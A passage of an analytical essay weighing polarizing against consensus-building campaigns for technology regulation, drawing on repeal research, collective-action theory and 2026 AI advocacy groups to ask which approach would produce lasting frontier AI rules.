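# Polarizing campaigns and consensus campaigns for technology regulation: which produce lasting rules, and what this implies for frontier AI

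## What counts as polarizing, and what counts as a lasting rule

Activists, scientists, unions and sometimes companies have campaigned for governments to ban, limit or supervise technologies, including nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops, cigarettes and research on human embryos. Some campaigners rallied people against an opponent, usually an industry, while others looked for terms that rival parties, experts and manufacturers could all accept. Organizers and policy advocates disagree about which approach produces rules that stay in force and restrict the harmful activities.

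The disagreement matters now to people who want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The public is receptive to such limits. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Campaigners can therefore still choose whether to tie their cause to one party.

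Advocates of AI regulation have already split over whether to run polarizing or consensus campaigns. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, maps the groups that spent money on the November 2026 midterm elections. One cluster, which Gage calls the AI Populists, wants to make AI industry donations politically damaging to accept and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. The Public First network, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, holds that both parties have to make the issue their own, and it backed candidates from each. An older dispute, laid out in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, is whether people worried about AI should work through experts and officials or build a mass movement. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, expects a popular movement to do more harm than good, partly because people would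 associate careful organizations with protesters they consider cranks.

### Confrontation and consensus as ends of a scale

Polarizing mobilization means recruiting and motivating supporters by setting them against a named opponent. It draws on outgroup hostility, which is dislike or anger toward a group that people see as opponents. Activists still repeat the organizer Saul Alinsky's advice to "pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it," which Engler and Engler quote with approval in *How to Make Sure Your Disruptive Protest Helps Your Cause*. The aim is to turn an abstract grievance into a dispute with somebody in particular. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven calls this process "dissensus." Movements take controversial stands so that people must choose a side and politicians must respond, as Engler explains in *Frances Fox Piven on Polarization as a Tool for Social Change*.

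Engler and Engler acknowledge in *Why Protests Work, Even When Not Everybody Likes Them* that when a protest wins sympathizers, it also drives other people away. Their example is the White Citizens' Councils, the segregationist groups that grew in the American South while the civil rights movement ran its best-known campaigns. Backlash is organized resistance of this kind, provoked by a campaign or a rule. It may weaken or reverse what the campaigners won.

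Consensus-building means seeking rules that rival parties, experts and at least part of the regulated industry accept. It differs from polarizing mobilization in degree. To judge where a campaign falls, it helps to check whether its appeals to supporters name an opponent and whether that opponent takes part in drafting the rule. The size of a movement doesn't show how polarizing it is, because millions can sign a petition for something both parties want, and three lobbyists can run a vicious campaign against one company.

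Many campaigns are polarizing in some respects and consensus campaigns in others. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest encampments, had a clear villain in the American financial industry. Yet its complaint drew agreement across parties. Engler and Engler cite a *Time* poll in which 86% of the people who knew of the protests, and 77% of the Republicans among them, agreed that Wall Street had too much influence in Washington. The Guardrails Alliance, which Gage counts among the AI Populists, is similarly mixed. Its slogan, quoted in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, is "AI billionaires are buying our elections", but rank-and-file employees of the AI companies organized it, and its five targets in the 2026 general election were four Republicans and a Democrat.

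A movement can also divide the work between moderates and a radical flank, whose demands or tactics are more extreme. The radical flank sometimes makes the moderates look reasonable, so officials prefer to deal with them. It can also discredit the whole movement, especially if the public sees violence. AI campaigners have faced the second possibility. *AI populism's warning shots* describes an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by a 20-year-old who had joined an online group of Pause AI, a movement that wants a halt to frontier development. The article leaves the motive open, but the conduct of people a campaign never recruited can still damage it.

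### Whom a campaign names as the opponent

Polarizing campaigns most often choose an industry as their opponent. The pseudonymous themayadecline, an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance, argues in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026) that any rule strong enough to reduce the danger from AI would also cut the companies' profits, and that nobody should expect the leading AI laboratories to be allies once such a rule is under consideration. Hostility to an industry need not follow party lines. Local resistance to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, draws in both progressives and Trump voters, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). But an industry has money to fight back. Super PACs (political spending groups) that represent AI investors spent $27.9 million in the 2026 cycle, by Gage's figures.

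Other campaigns target a political party. In October 2026 the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of advertising against four Republican members of the House (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). It accused them of voting in May 2025 to block state regulation of AI. The vote was for a whole budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Six weeks later the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and its chief sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted for the removal. Within sixteen months, an issue on which the Senate had been nearly unanimous became an accusation against one party. Because it attacks one party, a campaign of this sort is almost bound to push the parties apart.

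Campaigners can also turn on the people who use a technology. *AI populism's warning shots* mentions "AI witchhunts among creatives", in which artists and writers look for colleagues who use AI. Making opponents of users hurts a campaign because they far outnumber executives, they vote, and many of them might otherwise have joined.

Campaigns against regulation often invoke the remaining kind of opponent, a foreign country. Gage describes the investors who oppose AI regulation as believing, among other things, that regulation helps China. Rivalry with China can also justify restrictions, for example on exports of advanced chips, so hostility to a foreign country can support either strict or lax rules. The parties may respond to it differently. In Labow's poll, Democrats and Republicans differed over how much weight the government should give to competition with other countries.

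### Disagreement, dislike and sorting

"Polarization" can mean several things that need not occur together. The simplest is disagreement over policy. In the same poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but the parties differed on how much to prioritize limiting environmental harm.

Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the United States, the share of partisans with a very unfavorable view of the other party rose from 19% in 1994 to 58% in 2022, according to figures cited as background in *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms* (Finkel, Landry and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own surveys compared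 the thermometer with a broader measure that also asked whether opponents seemed incomprehensible or evil. Only the broader measure consistently predicted support for undemocratic tactics. Low thermometer ratings alone are therefore weaker evidence that a new government will repeal its predecessor's rules than the record of past repeals.

Partisan sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. Environmentalism is the standard American example. Heninger (2024), in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, calls it extremely partisan and doubts that this was inevitable. Sorting can happen without changing overall support. Suppose two parties have 50 voters each, and 50 of the 100 voters favor a rule. The issue is unsorted if each party has 25 supporters of the rule and heavily sorted if one has 45 and the other has 5, though total support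 is the same.

*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) links disagreement and dislike in a mathematical model. Voters hold positions along a line, and a cutoff divides them into a left group and a right group. Affective polarization is the average animosity across all voters. It rises when views become more polarized around the cutoff, but it can also rise for other reasons. The model then adds a divisive issue and a "common-value" issue, on which voters' positions lie closer together. If views on the common-value issue are similar enough, drawing attention to the divisive issue raises both disagreement and dislike, even if nobody changes their mind about either issue. Although the model's electorate is idealized, the result gives a reason to watch which topics campaigners talk about, as well as whom they attack. Judging by Labow's figures, human control of AI looks like a common-value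 issue and AI's environmental harm like a divisive one.

McCoy, Rahman and Somer (2018), in *Polarization and the Global Crisis of Democracy*, use "polarization" more broadly, for the process in which a society's many differences line up along a single dimension and people come to see politics as "Us" versus "Them". A fight with one industry can stay well short of that. But *Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies* warns that polarizing politics, though it can help excluded groups win reform, always risks taking on a life of its own and destroying the channels through which opponents might compromise.

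### Four tests of a rule

We can compare cases as different as nuclear power and embryo research by asking whether governments adopted a rule, whether it lasted, whether it fitted the hazard, and whether the parties divided over it.

A rule counts as adopted only if it is binding. Statutes, regulations and treaties qualify, as does a refusal to issue permits, which works as a ban for as long as officials keep it up. Election results do not qualify. By Gage's count, all eleven of the AI Populists' targets lost in November 2026 (one candidate appears twice because two groups opposed him), but those defeats did not by themselves limit any AI model. Voters in ten states came closer to adopting a rule on the same day, when they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

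Adoption also doesn't show how much the campaign contributed. That contribution is the probability of the rule with the campaign minus its probability without it. Observers tend to set the first number at 100% because the rule passed. Suppose a rule had a 40% chance without a campaign and a 60% chance with one. The campaign contributed 20 percentage points, but an observer who treats the outcome as certain will credit it with 60 percentage points. Nobody can measure either probability directly, so these estimates are judgments.

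A rule's durability is how long it stays in force and officials keep enforcing it, especially after a change of government. Surviving one government that opposed the rule is better evidence of durability than lasting two decades under governments that supported it. Repeal is the most visible way for a rule to end, but an agency can also stop inspecting. Through preemption, a single federal law can override all fifty states' laws on the same subject, as the 2025 moratorium would have done for AI. A rule also creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival, an effect called policy feedback. For instance, firms that have paid to comply may defend a rule so that rivals cannot undercut them, while firms that it shuts out have strong reason to attack it.

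Recent rules can only be classed as "untested". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will face President Trump for the last two years of his term (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). If that Congress passed a federal AI law, the first change of president after it would come in January 2029.

Targeting is how closely a rule's restrictions match the activities that cause the harm. A poorly targeted rule covers harmless activities or leaves out dangerous ones. People often disagree about whether a rule is well targeted because they disagree about the hazard, so a fair judgment has to state the campaigners' own account of the hazard and compare it with later evidence. For example, a local ban on data centers gives roughly the desired protection to a resident who fears higher electricity bills, but very little to someone who fears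 that a frontier model will escape its makers' control, because the company can build in another county. Gage's factions disagree about the hazard in this way. The safety groups fear catastrophe from advanced AI, and the populists think the problem is who controls it.

The evidence for party division is legislative votes, party platforms and polls from both before and after the campaign, since a campaign cannot have caused a split that came first. The degree of division also matters. In Labow's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, so the parties were 22 points apart but a majority of each agreed. With the same gap at 61% and 39%, the parties would have been on opposite sides.

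### What a few cases can show

The campaigns over nuclear power, genetically modified crops, tobacco, American environmental law, gene splicing and embryo research are a biased sample, because people remember them largely for having led to something. If nine in ten hostile campaigns collapsed within a year, a list of famous ones would not show it, and failed negotiations leave even less trace than failed protests. The list can also miss early successes, because a technology that campaigners stopped at the start tends to look as if it had never been viable.

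McAdam, in *Movement Emergence and Success*, calls sustained movements "exceedingly rare events". He supports the point with a study, conducted with Hilary Boudet, of 20 communities where developers had proposed large energy projects that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a significant environmental risk. The study avoids part of the problem because it selected communities for their exposure to a risk, whether or not anyone there protested. No comparable list exists of every technology that somebody might have campaigned against.

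A campaign's effect is hard to separate from other causes, even when the campaign is recent. Gage cautions that most of the AI Populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the money is hard to distinguish from that of the Democratic wave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, add that although 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, larger shares cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Historical cases have the same problem, with decades of other events mixed in. A handful of them are enough to refute a claim that conflict never yields lasting rules, or that it always does, and to show how a rule survived or fell, but not to estimate how likely either outcome is.

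Three views of how campaigns affect rules are worth testing. Many organizers believe that a campaign must name an opponent to make a scattered public angry and attentive enough to force a rule past a rich industry. Advocates of broad coalitions reply that rules last when both parties and part of the industry accept them, because few people then want to undo them. Skeptics think that economic interests, political institutions and chance events decide most outcomes, and that a campaign's tone changes little.

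## The case for naming an opponent

Organizers who want campaigns to name an opponent usually reason in four steps. First, a rule that protects everyone gives no one a strong reason to fight for it, while the few firms that would bear its cost have a strong reason to fight against it. Second, open conflict improves the rule's chances by drawing in people who would otherwise stay out. Third, anger at identifiable people draws in these bystanders more reliably than a statement of risk does. Fourth, elected officials then act because they would lose votes by doing nothing. The argument needs all four steps, and each is open to objection.

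### Why people who would benefit stay at home

The argument starts from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputed the view of some political scientists that people form groups when they need them. One of them, Arthur Bentley, had described a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were ruining the roads. Bentley thought the taxpayers were "bound to win" eventually and make the owners fit wider tires, even if many taxpayers had never heard of the dispute. Olson objected that Bentley said very little about how the taxpayers' interest would become effective pressure. Good roads benefit even people who didn't campaign for them, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. Unless a group is small, Olson wrote in a passage quoted by Elinor Ostrom, it needs "coercion or some other special device" to make its members act in their common interest.

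Suppose a safety rule for AI would be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million people and would cost four companies $50 million a year each. The public would gain $500 million a year and the companies would lose $200 million. But a citizen who spends an evening writing to a legislator gives up more than $5 worth of time for a tiny change in the rule's chances. A company that could lower those chances by ten percentage points could justify spending up to $5 million a year to do so. Each company is also tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* stresses that Olson's main puzzle was how special-interest groups get members to pay their dues. Still, four companies can solve that problem far more easily than 100 million people can.

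Olson's logic is also a problem for campaigners because it implies that harm alone will not produce a movement. He argued that if suffering were enough, the main British unions would have begun during the Industrial Revolution rather than in the placid period after 1850, though he allowed that laws banning unions for part of the earlier period may also have mattered. Advocates of polarizing mobilization see anger as the missing incentive, since angry people get some satisfaction from taking part. Olson's theory supports a quieter remedy at least as well, which is to recruit a small group with a lot to lose, such as the artists who have sued AI companies over copyright.

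The step also fails for some rules. A limit on training future models would mainly affect a few developers, but a ban on existing chatbots would affect everyone who uses them, so the campaign would face opposition from a large public as well as a small industry.

### How a fight draws in bystanders

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained why the weaker side in a dispute should want an audience. If Tom and Dick are quarreling, he said, Harry's intervention changes the conflict "no matter what Harry does". His address *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) describes a constant struggle over how many people take part. The winning side tries to keep a dispute private, where it knows the balance of forces in advance, while the losing side appeals to public authority.

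Many disputes over AI policy take place in private. Industry representatives made up more than half of an expert group that advised the European Commission on AI, and OpenAI lobbied to keep systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. Few outsiders follow this kind of consultation, while the companies have the resources to attend all of it. An accusation against a named company is easier to follow. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "nothing attracts a crowd as quickly as a fight" (quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*).

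Whether the crowd helps campaigners depends on whose side it takes. Suppose 10 campaigners face 30 company lobbyists, and a public row brings in 1,000 bystanders. If 60% of the bystanders back the campaigners, the campaigners outnumber their opponents by 610 to 430. If only 45% do, they are outnumbered by 580 to 460. The argument therefore works best for a cause that is already popular, as slowing AI down appears to be. Schattschneider thought it extremely unlikely that a growing conflict would reinforce both sides equally, but he expected it to reinforce both, and said in 1957 that no conflict can develop without "a tremendous consolidation of forces on both sides". The AI investors' spending on the 2026 elections is an example of consolidation on the other side, although nobody can tell how much they would have spent anyway.

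Schattschneider also saw that the people who start a fight may dislike what it becomes. The Democratic Party's growth after 1932 set its old organizations against the newcomers. An AI campaign that begins with catastrophic risk and recruits people over jobs or electricity bills could end up with members who want a different rule than its founders do. A larger conflict, such as the one between the parties, can also absorb a smaller one. He called this a flank attack and considered it the greatest hazard in the development of any conflict. He offered all this as a way of looking at politics that could not be proved, so it explains how a public fight might help a campaign but not how often one does.

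Even during a campaign, campaigners have trouble knowing whether the audience supports them. According to *Contending in Front of an Audience*, movements and their opponents must both rely on indirect signals, such as how many people the other side can mobilize. A loud minority on either side can mislead officials about how much support it has.

### Anger at somebody

In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) describes three components of the political thinking that supports joining a fight rather than just watching it: a sense of injustice, a belief that "we" can change something, and an idea of who "we" are, usually in opposition to some "they". The sense of injustice is a "hot cognition", a judgment loaded with emotion, and it requires people to see human beings as partly responsible for the harm. Without an adversary, the target "is likely to remain an abstraction",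 like hunger or disease. Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing research on framing (how movements present an issue), likewise list a clear "we" and an obvious "they" among the features of a successful frame.

"Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe" states a risk, while "The head of this company thinks his product could kill people, and he is building it anyway" gives listeners a person to be angry with and something that person could stop doing. Alinsky's advice to personalize the target has the same purpose. Because organizations can pass blame from one office to another, he told organizers to pick a responsible individual and ignore attempts to shift it.

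Gamson cautioned that the lack of a political outlook that supports action explains, at best, part of people's inaction. Some people agree with a movement but doubt that it can win, or have a sick child at home. Others join because their friends have, and acquire the outlook afterwards. The organizers da Rui and Fournes cite McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organizing experience, and much less in the strength of their convictions. A movement that took this seriously would spend more effort on getting members to bring their friends than on sharpening its attacks.

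Events may also matter more than a campaign's messages. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch expects progress in AI to be the main driver of its growth.

Research on framing doesn't settle whether naming a villain gets more people to act than a warning does. Benford (1997) complained that his field had neglected systematic empirical studies. *The Psychology of Framing*, a review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), concludes more generally that the framing of a discussion can influence how people think, feel and act.

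### Lessons drawn from earlier protests

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in AI protests wrote two studies of what AI campaigners could learn from older movements. One compared protests over six technologies: outdoor geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. The researcher chose cases where, as with AI, companies or rival states were driving the technology, or where protesters had similar reasons for stopping it, and spent only a few hours reading about each.

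The study then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of each outcome. The estimates were 30 to 60 points for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering test, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons. These are guesses, and the researcher warned that they may rest on misreadings of the history.

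The other study covered only GM crops and drew on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. It recommended that AI protest groups stress injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilize the public. European campaigners had called the crops morally unacceptable and attacked one company, Monsanto, as "Monsatan". AI protesters were using slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" and blaming the arms race, or "Moloch", a monster that stands for humanity's failures to cooperate. The researcher wanted them to attack executives who admit the danger and carry on, or to object that a few chief executives were deciding for everyone.

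There is less evidence for this advice than for the history. The researcher spent about ten hours on the social movement literature and was less confident about the lessons for AI. The GM campaigners had sympathetic parties in several governments, so their success cannot be attributed to their message. According to the study, the main obstacle for AI protesters is that they lack such allies, which a better slogan would not change.

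The comparison of six technologies includes a counterexample. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s collected several million signatures by warning about nuclear war, a danger people could picture because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. A campaign may not need a villain if the risk is vivid enough, and the main problem with warning of a "10% chance of extinction" may be that few people can imagine it.

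The researcher conceded that a campaign that casts AI companies as villains could lose the support of some of the people most worried about AI, because they work for those companies. GM campaigners never had to consider this risk.

### Moral stigma as a restraint

An entry in a 2023 essay contest about how soon human-level AI might arrive took hostility much further. The essayist predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would lead the public to see AI research as evil. Researchers would leave for respectable fields, investors would sell, and the stigma would spread from a small laboratory to the large corporation that owned it. Banks, landlords and chip suppliers would turn AI companies away. Laws would follow easily, as bans on chemical weapons did after the First World War and bans on human cloning after the 1990s. The public would help enforce these laws by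 reporting offenders.

If this is right, stigma could make a rule last longer, because neighbors and colleagues keep disapproving after an agency stops inspecting. The essayist predicted a backlash but took no position on whether it would be good.

The historical examples support a narrower claim, because mustard gas and human cloning disgusted people of all parties, and the disgust attached to a practice more than to an industry. Da Rui and Fournes accept that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it, though they think the commercial incentives for AI are too strong for that to happen again. Stigma is also hard to confine to its intended targets. It would reach the safety researchers inside AI companies, and the people most sensitive to disapproval would leave first. The triggers on the essayist's list also have little to do with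 the most capable models. Outrage about sexual chatbots, for example, would most likely produce a law about sexual chatbots. This gives some support to Leicht's fear that a popular movement will do more harm than good.

### Votes, and what officials offer in return

PauseAI has set out the last step in most detail. It wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* says that persuading politicians to open treaty talks requires "public awareness, public support, and finally a feeling of responsibility" on their part. It describes the core problem as politicians' lack of information and emotional understanding.

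Da Rui and Fournes, who write for the same organization, now put more weight on incentives. They argue that politicians have heard good briefings, but "what policymakers hear doesn't align with what their incentives reward". Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 and asked for more public support. A politician in that position would have to use political capital to oppose an industry that her own government is courting, and few voters would thank her. *Explaining the Joke*, another defense of PauseAI, likewise argues that politicians need to know that constituents will back them if they take the lead.

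This is a plausible account of why sympathetic politicians do nothing, but Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for it, because asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline.

PauseAI accepts that officials respond to votes, but not that campaigners should stir up hostility to win them. Da Rui and Fournes describe AI laboratories as "caught in a race to the bottom", which blames the companies and partly excuses them. They want a nonpartisan movement, refuse to associate that movement with general anti-AI sentiment, and list polarization among the ways it could fail. PauseAI also does not endorse disruptive civil disobedience, whose effect on public support is disputed. Its British branch did march past OpenAI's London offices with about 300 people in February 2026, alongside Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* presents this as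 coalition-building between two camps long at odds. PauseAI's case for a mass movement therefore doesn't depend on the case for a villain.

Votes may also achieve less than campaigners hope. Most voters can't tell a strict AI rule from a weak one, but the companies' lawyers can, so an official can satisfy both with a weak rule that sounds tough. Extinction Rebellion, the British climate movement, demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, and the government adopted a target of 2050. The researcher who compared the six technologies still counted this as a success, because the movement probably brought the pledge forward by one to three years. Many countries also declared a climate emergency after the protests, though such declarations don't cut emissions by themselves.

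Alinsky had a rule for this problem, though people quote it less often than his rule about picking a target: "The price of a successful attack is a constructive alternative" (quoted in Texas Politics). Without an alternative, the opponent can agree that something must be done and ask the campaigners what to do. The Citizens Handbook describes one of his best-known threats, a leaked plan for large numbers of poor people to occupy every washroom at Chicago's O'Hare Airport. The city quickly agreed to act on a promise it had made long before to a community organization, which already knew exactly what it wanted.

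Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI doesn't typically write policy and relies on groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to do so. If anger at AI companies peaks before those groups have a text that legislators can pass, the companies will have their own drafts to offer.

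## The case for a broad coalition

Advocates of consensus-building accept a milder rule because they expect it to survive the next election. They argue that a party that loses a fight over a rule has reason to promise repeal and to keep that promise once in office. Democrats passed a set of clean-energy tax credits in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans rolled them back in July 2025 in a budget law that no Democrat voted for, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy*. Heninger calls environmentalism extremely partisan, which makes it a cautionary example for AI campaigners who fear the same outcome.

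Industry acceptance should help too, because firms that accept a rule have little reason to fund efforts to repeal it. In a project description on the grant database Grantome, the political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan write that people who expect Congress to rescind or revise a law will not invest in complying with it. A company that expects a safety rule to be gone in three years puts off hiring the staff to meet it, so it loses no investment when the rule is repealed.

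Rivals also find it easier to cooperate when few voters are watching. Dobson and Lollis (2026) cite evidence that broad coalitions help bills through committee and into law. They also note that some legislators reject deals that would move policy in their own direction, because primary voters may punish them for seeming too willing to compromise. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee found that senators split along party lines more often once a president took up an issue, even when the issue had little to do with left and right. The publicity that draws in Schattschneider's bystanders may therefore also prevent a deal.

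A partisan campaign can still be the better route if a broad coalition would make passage much less likely. Suppose a party hostile to AI rules has a 25% chance of winning full control of Congress and the presidency in each four-year term. With that control, it has a 50% chance of repealing a rule its rivals forced through and a 5% chance of repealing one it helped write. After three terms, the partisan rule has a 67% chance of still being in force and the bipartisan rule 96%. But if bringing in the other party cuts the chance of passage from 30% to 15%, the partisan campaign has a 20% chance of producing a rule that is still in force after three terms, and the broad coalition 14%. Under these assumptions, the broad coalition is the better route only if its chance of passage is at least about 70% of the partisan campaign's.

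### What the record of repeals shows

Research on how long laws last gives the argument mixed support. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracks the spending of every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. According to political scientist Eric Patashnik, who summarized one of its results in a Niskanen Center interview, a program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending each year during its first ten years. At that rate, between 34% and 40% of new programs would change or end within a decade. Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a program was more likely to end or shrink as the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created it. The alternation argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence covers only spending programs, and Congress can cut funding for a program more easily than it can repeal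 a prohibition.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, studied outright repeal and found 89 major cases between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long spell in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, their summary of the research, gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after decades as the "permanent minority". According to their model, an increase of one standard deviation in the party's cohesion roughly tripled the probability of repeal that year (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater cohesion made no difference.

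These numbers describe the Congress that repeals a law, so they don't show whether laws passed with votes from both parties were less likely to be repealed than others. A small probability can also remain small after it triples. And the parties can agree to end a rule as well as to create one. The best-known repeal of those years, of the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8 in 1999, and a Democratic president signed it.

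Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant laws went before Congress amended them. Their result is awkward for advocates of broad coalitions. Laws written by diverse coalitions, in periods of divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically, were less durable than laws written by strong, unified coalitions, which can write down what they want and protect it.

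The finding is weaker evidence against broad coalitions than it first appears. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, so an AI safety rule that Congress tightened after three years would count as short-lived. A diverse Congress is also different from a broad vote, since a party in full control can pass a law that most of the opposition supports. But compromises may still be less durable, because negotiators often settle disputes with vague wording that somebody has to interpret later. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) found in *Stepping on Congress* that divided government and disagreement between the chambers also made courts more likely to take up a major law.

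The most famous repeal campaigns do not fit the broad-coalition view well. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan 2025) identifies three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned alcohol, had a nonpartisan origin, and 32 states had already passed dry laws, yet it lasted fourteen years. Republicans were behind the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which curbed labor unions, though most House Democrats voted for it. Democratic platforms called for the repeal of all or part of it nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the section they most disliked is still law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, the Democrats' health insurance law, passed on a party-line vote. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it and still failed to repeal most of it in 2017. Ragusa and Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse* begins with this puzzle.

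Three extreme cases can't establish a rate, and the last law, the Affordable Care Act, did not survive intact. Scheffler (2024) notes that Congress and the courts have removed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. For example, Congress repealed a long-term care insurance program in 2013 and a tax on expensive health plans in 2019. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to trade-offs between getting a law enacted and entrenching it. The parts that people had come to depend on, such as subsidized coverage, lasted much better.

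Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) helps to explain the pattern. It argues that a reform lasts if it rearranges the interests around it after it passes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had strong support from both parties, but the groups that lost their tax breaks could still ask for new ones, and Congress gave many of them what they wanted. Airline deregulation, adopted in 1978, lasted after Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and the airlines rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, so few of them had a stake in going back. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) covers the opposite process, in which a policy provokes the people it burdens into organizing against it. This can happen even to a law with bipartisan support. Large majorities of both parties passed a Medicare expansion in 1988, and Congress repealed it seventeen months later, after older people objected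 to paying for it.

For AI, the vote count at passage may therefore matter less than how companies respond to the rule in the following years. Even a rule that both parties endorsed would gain no defenders if no company adjusted to it.

### Why a law usually needs both parties

The evidence that broad coalitions help laws pass is stronger than the evidence that they help laws last. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined the votes on laws Congress passed between 1973 and 2016. On average, 66% of the House minority party voted for landmark laws. Only 19% of those laws passed over the opposition of most minority-party senators. They found little sign that lawmaking had become more partisan, despite decades of growing party unity.

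They also listed 254 priorities that majority parties set between 1985 and 2016. The majority got nothing on 49% of them and most of what it wanted on 20%. It got most of what it wanted on only ten items (4%) over the opposition of most of the other party in both chambers and without an endorsement from any of that party's leaders.

Votes from both parties aren't proof of agreement, however. Curry and Lee observe that a minority may support a bill that is going to pass anyway in order to share the credit. The ten one-party victories also did not prove especially fragile. Three of them, the Family and Medical Leave Act, the "motor voter" registration law and Medicare's prescription drug benefit, are still in force after more than twenty years. Each gives many people something they can notice, which a limit on training AI models would not.

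One-party lawmaking has also become easier in at least one respect. By Lee's account, Republicans enacted more of their party's priorities in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2017 and 2018, with a similar Senate majority and a smaller one in the House. Lee credits Trump's hold on his party and the decision to put those priorities into a single bill. That bill used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Because the procedure is meant for taxes and spending, a rule on how companies test their AI models would probably need 60 Senate votes to pass or repeal.

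The same obstacle can help a partisan campaign. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, used a formal model to show that dividing power among several bodies makes laws harder to repeal as well as harder to pass. A faction that briefly has enough power to pass an extreme law therefore has more reason to do so, because a quick repeal is less likely. Campaigners who expect one good chance in a decade could reasonably decide to use it without building a broad coalition.

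### Two vaccines

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how cultural loyalties shape people's views of risk, made a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of the route a policy takes. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013) compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B of the liver and HPV of the cervix, so one might have expected a cautious parent to object to both vaccines or to neither.

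Federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991 and later for adolescents who had missed it. In Kahan's account, state health officials then added it to the shots children need for school, largely out of public view, and most parents heard about it from their pediatrician. Nearly every state came to require it, with little sign of a party divide.

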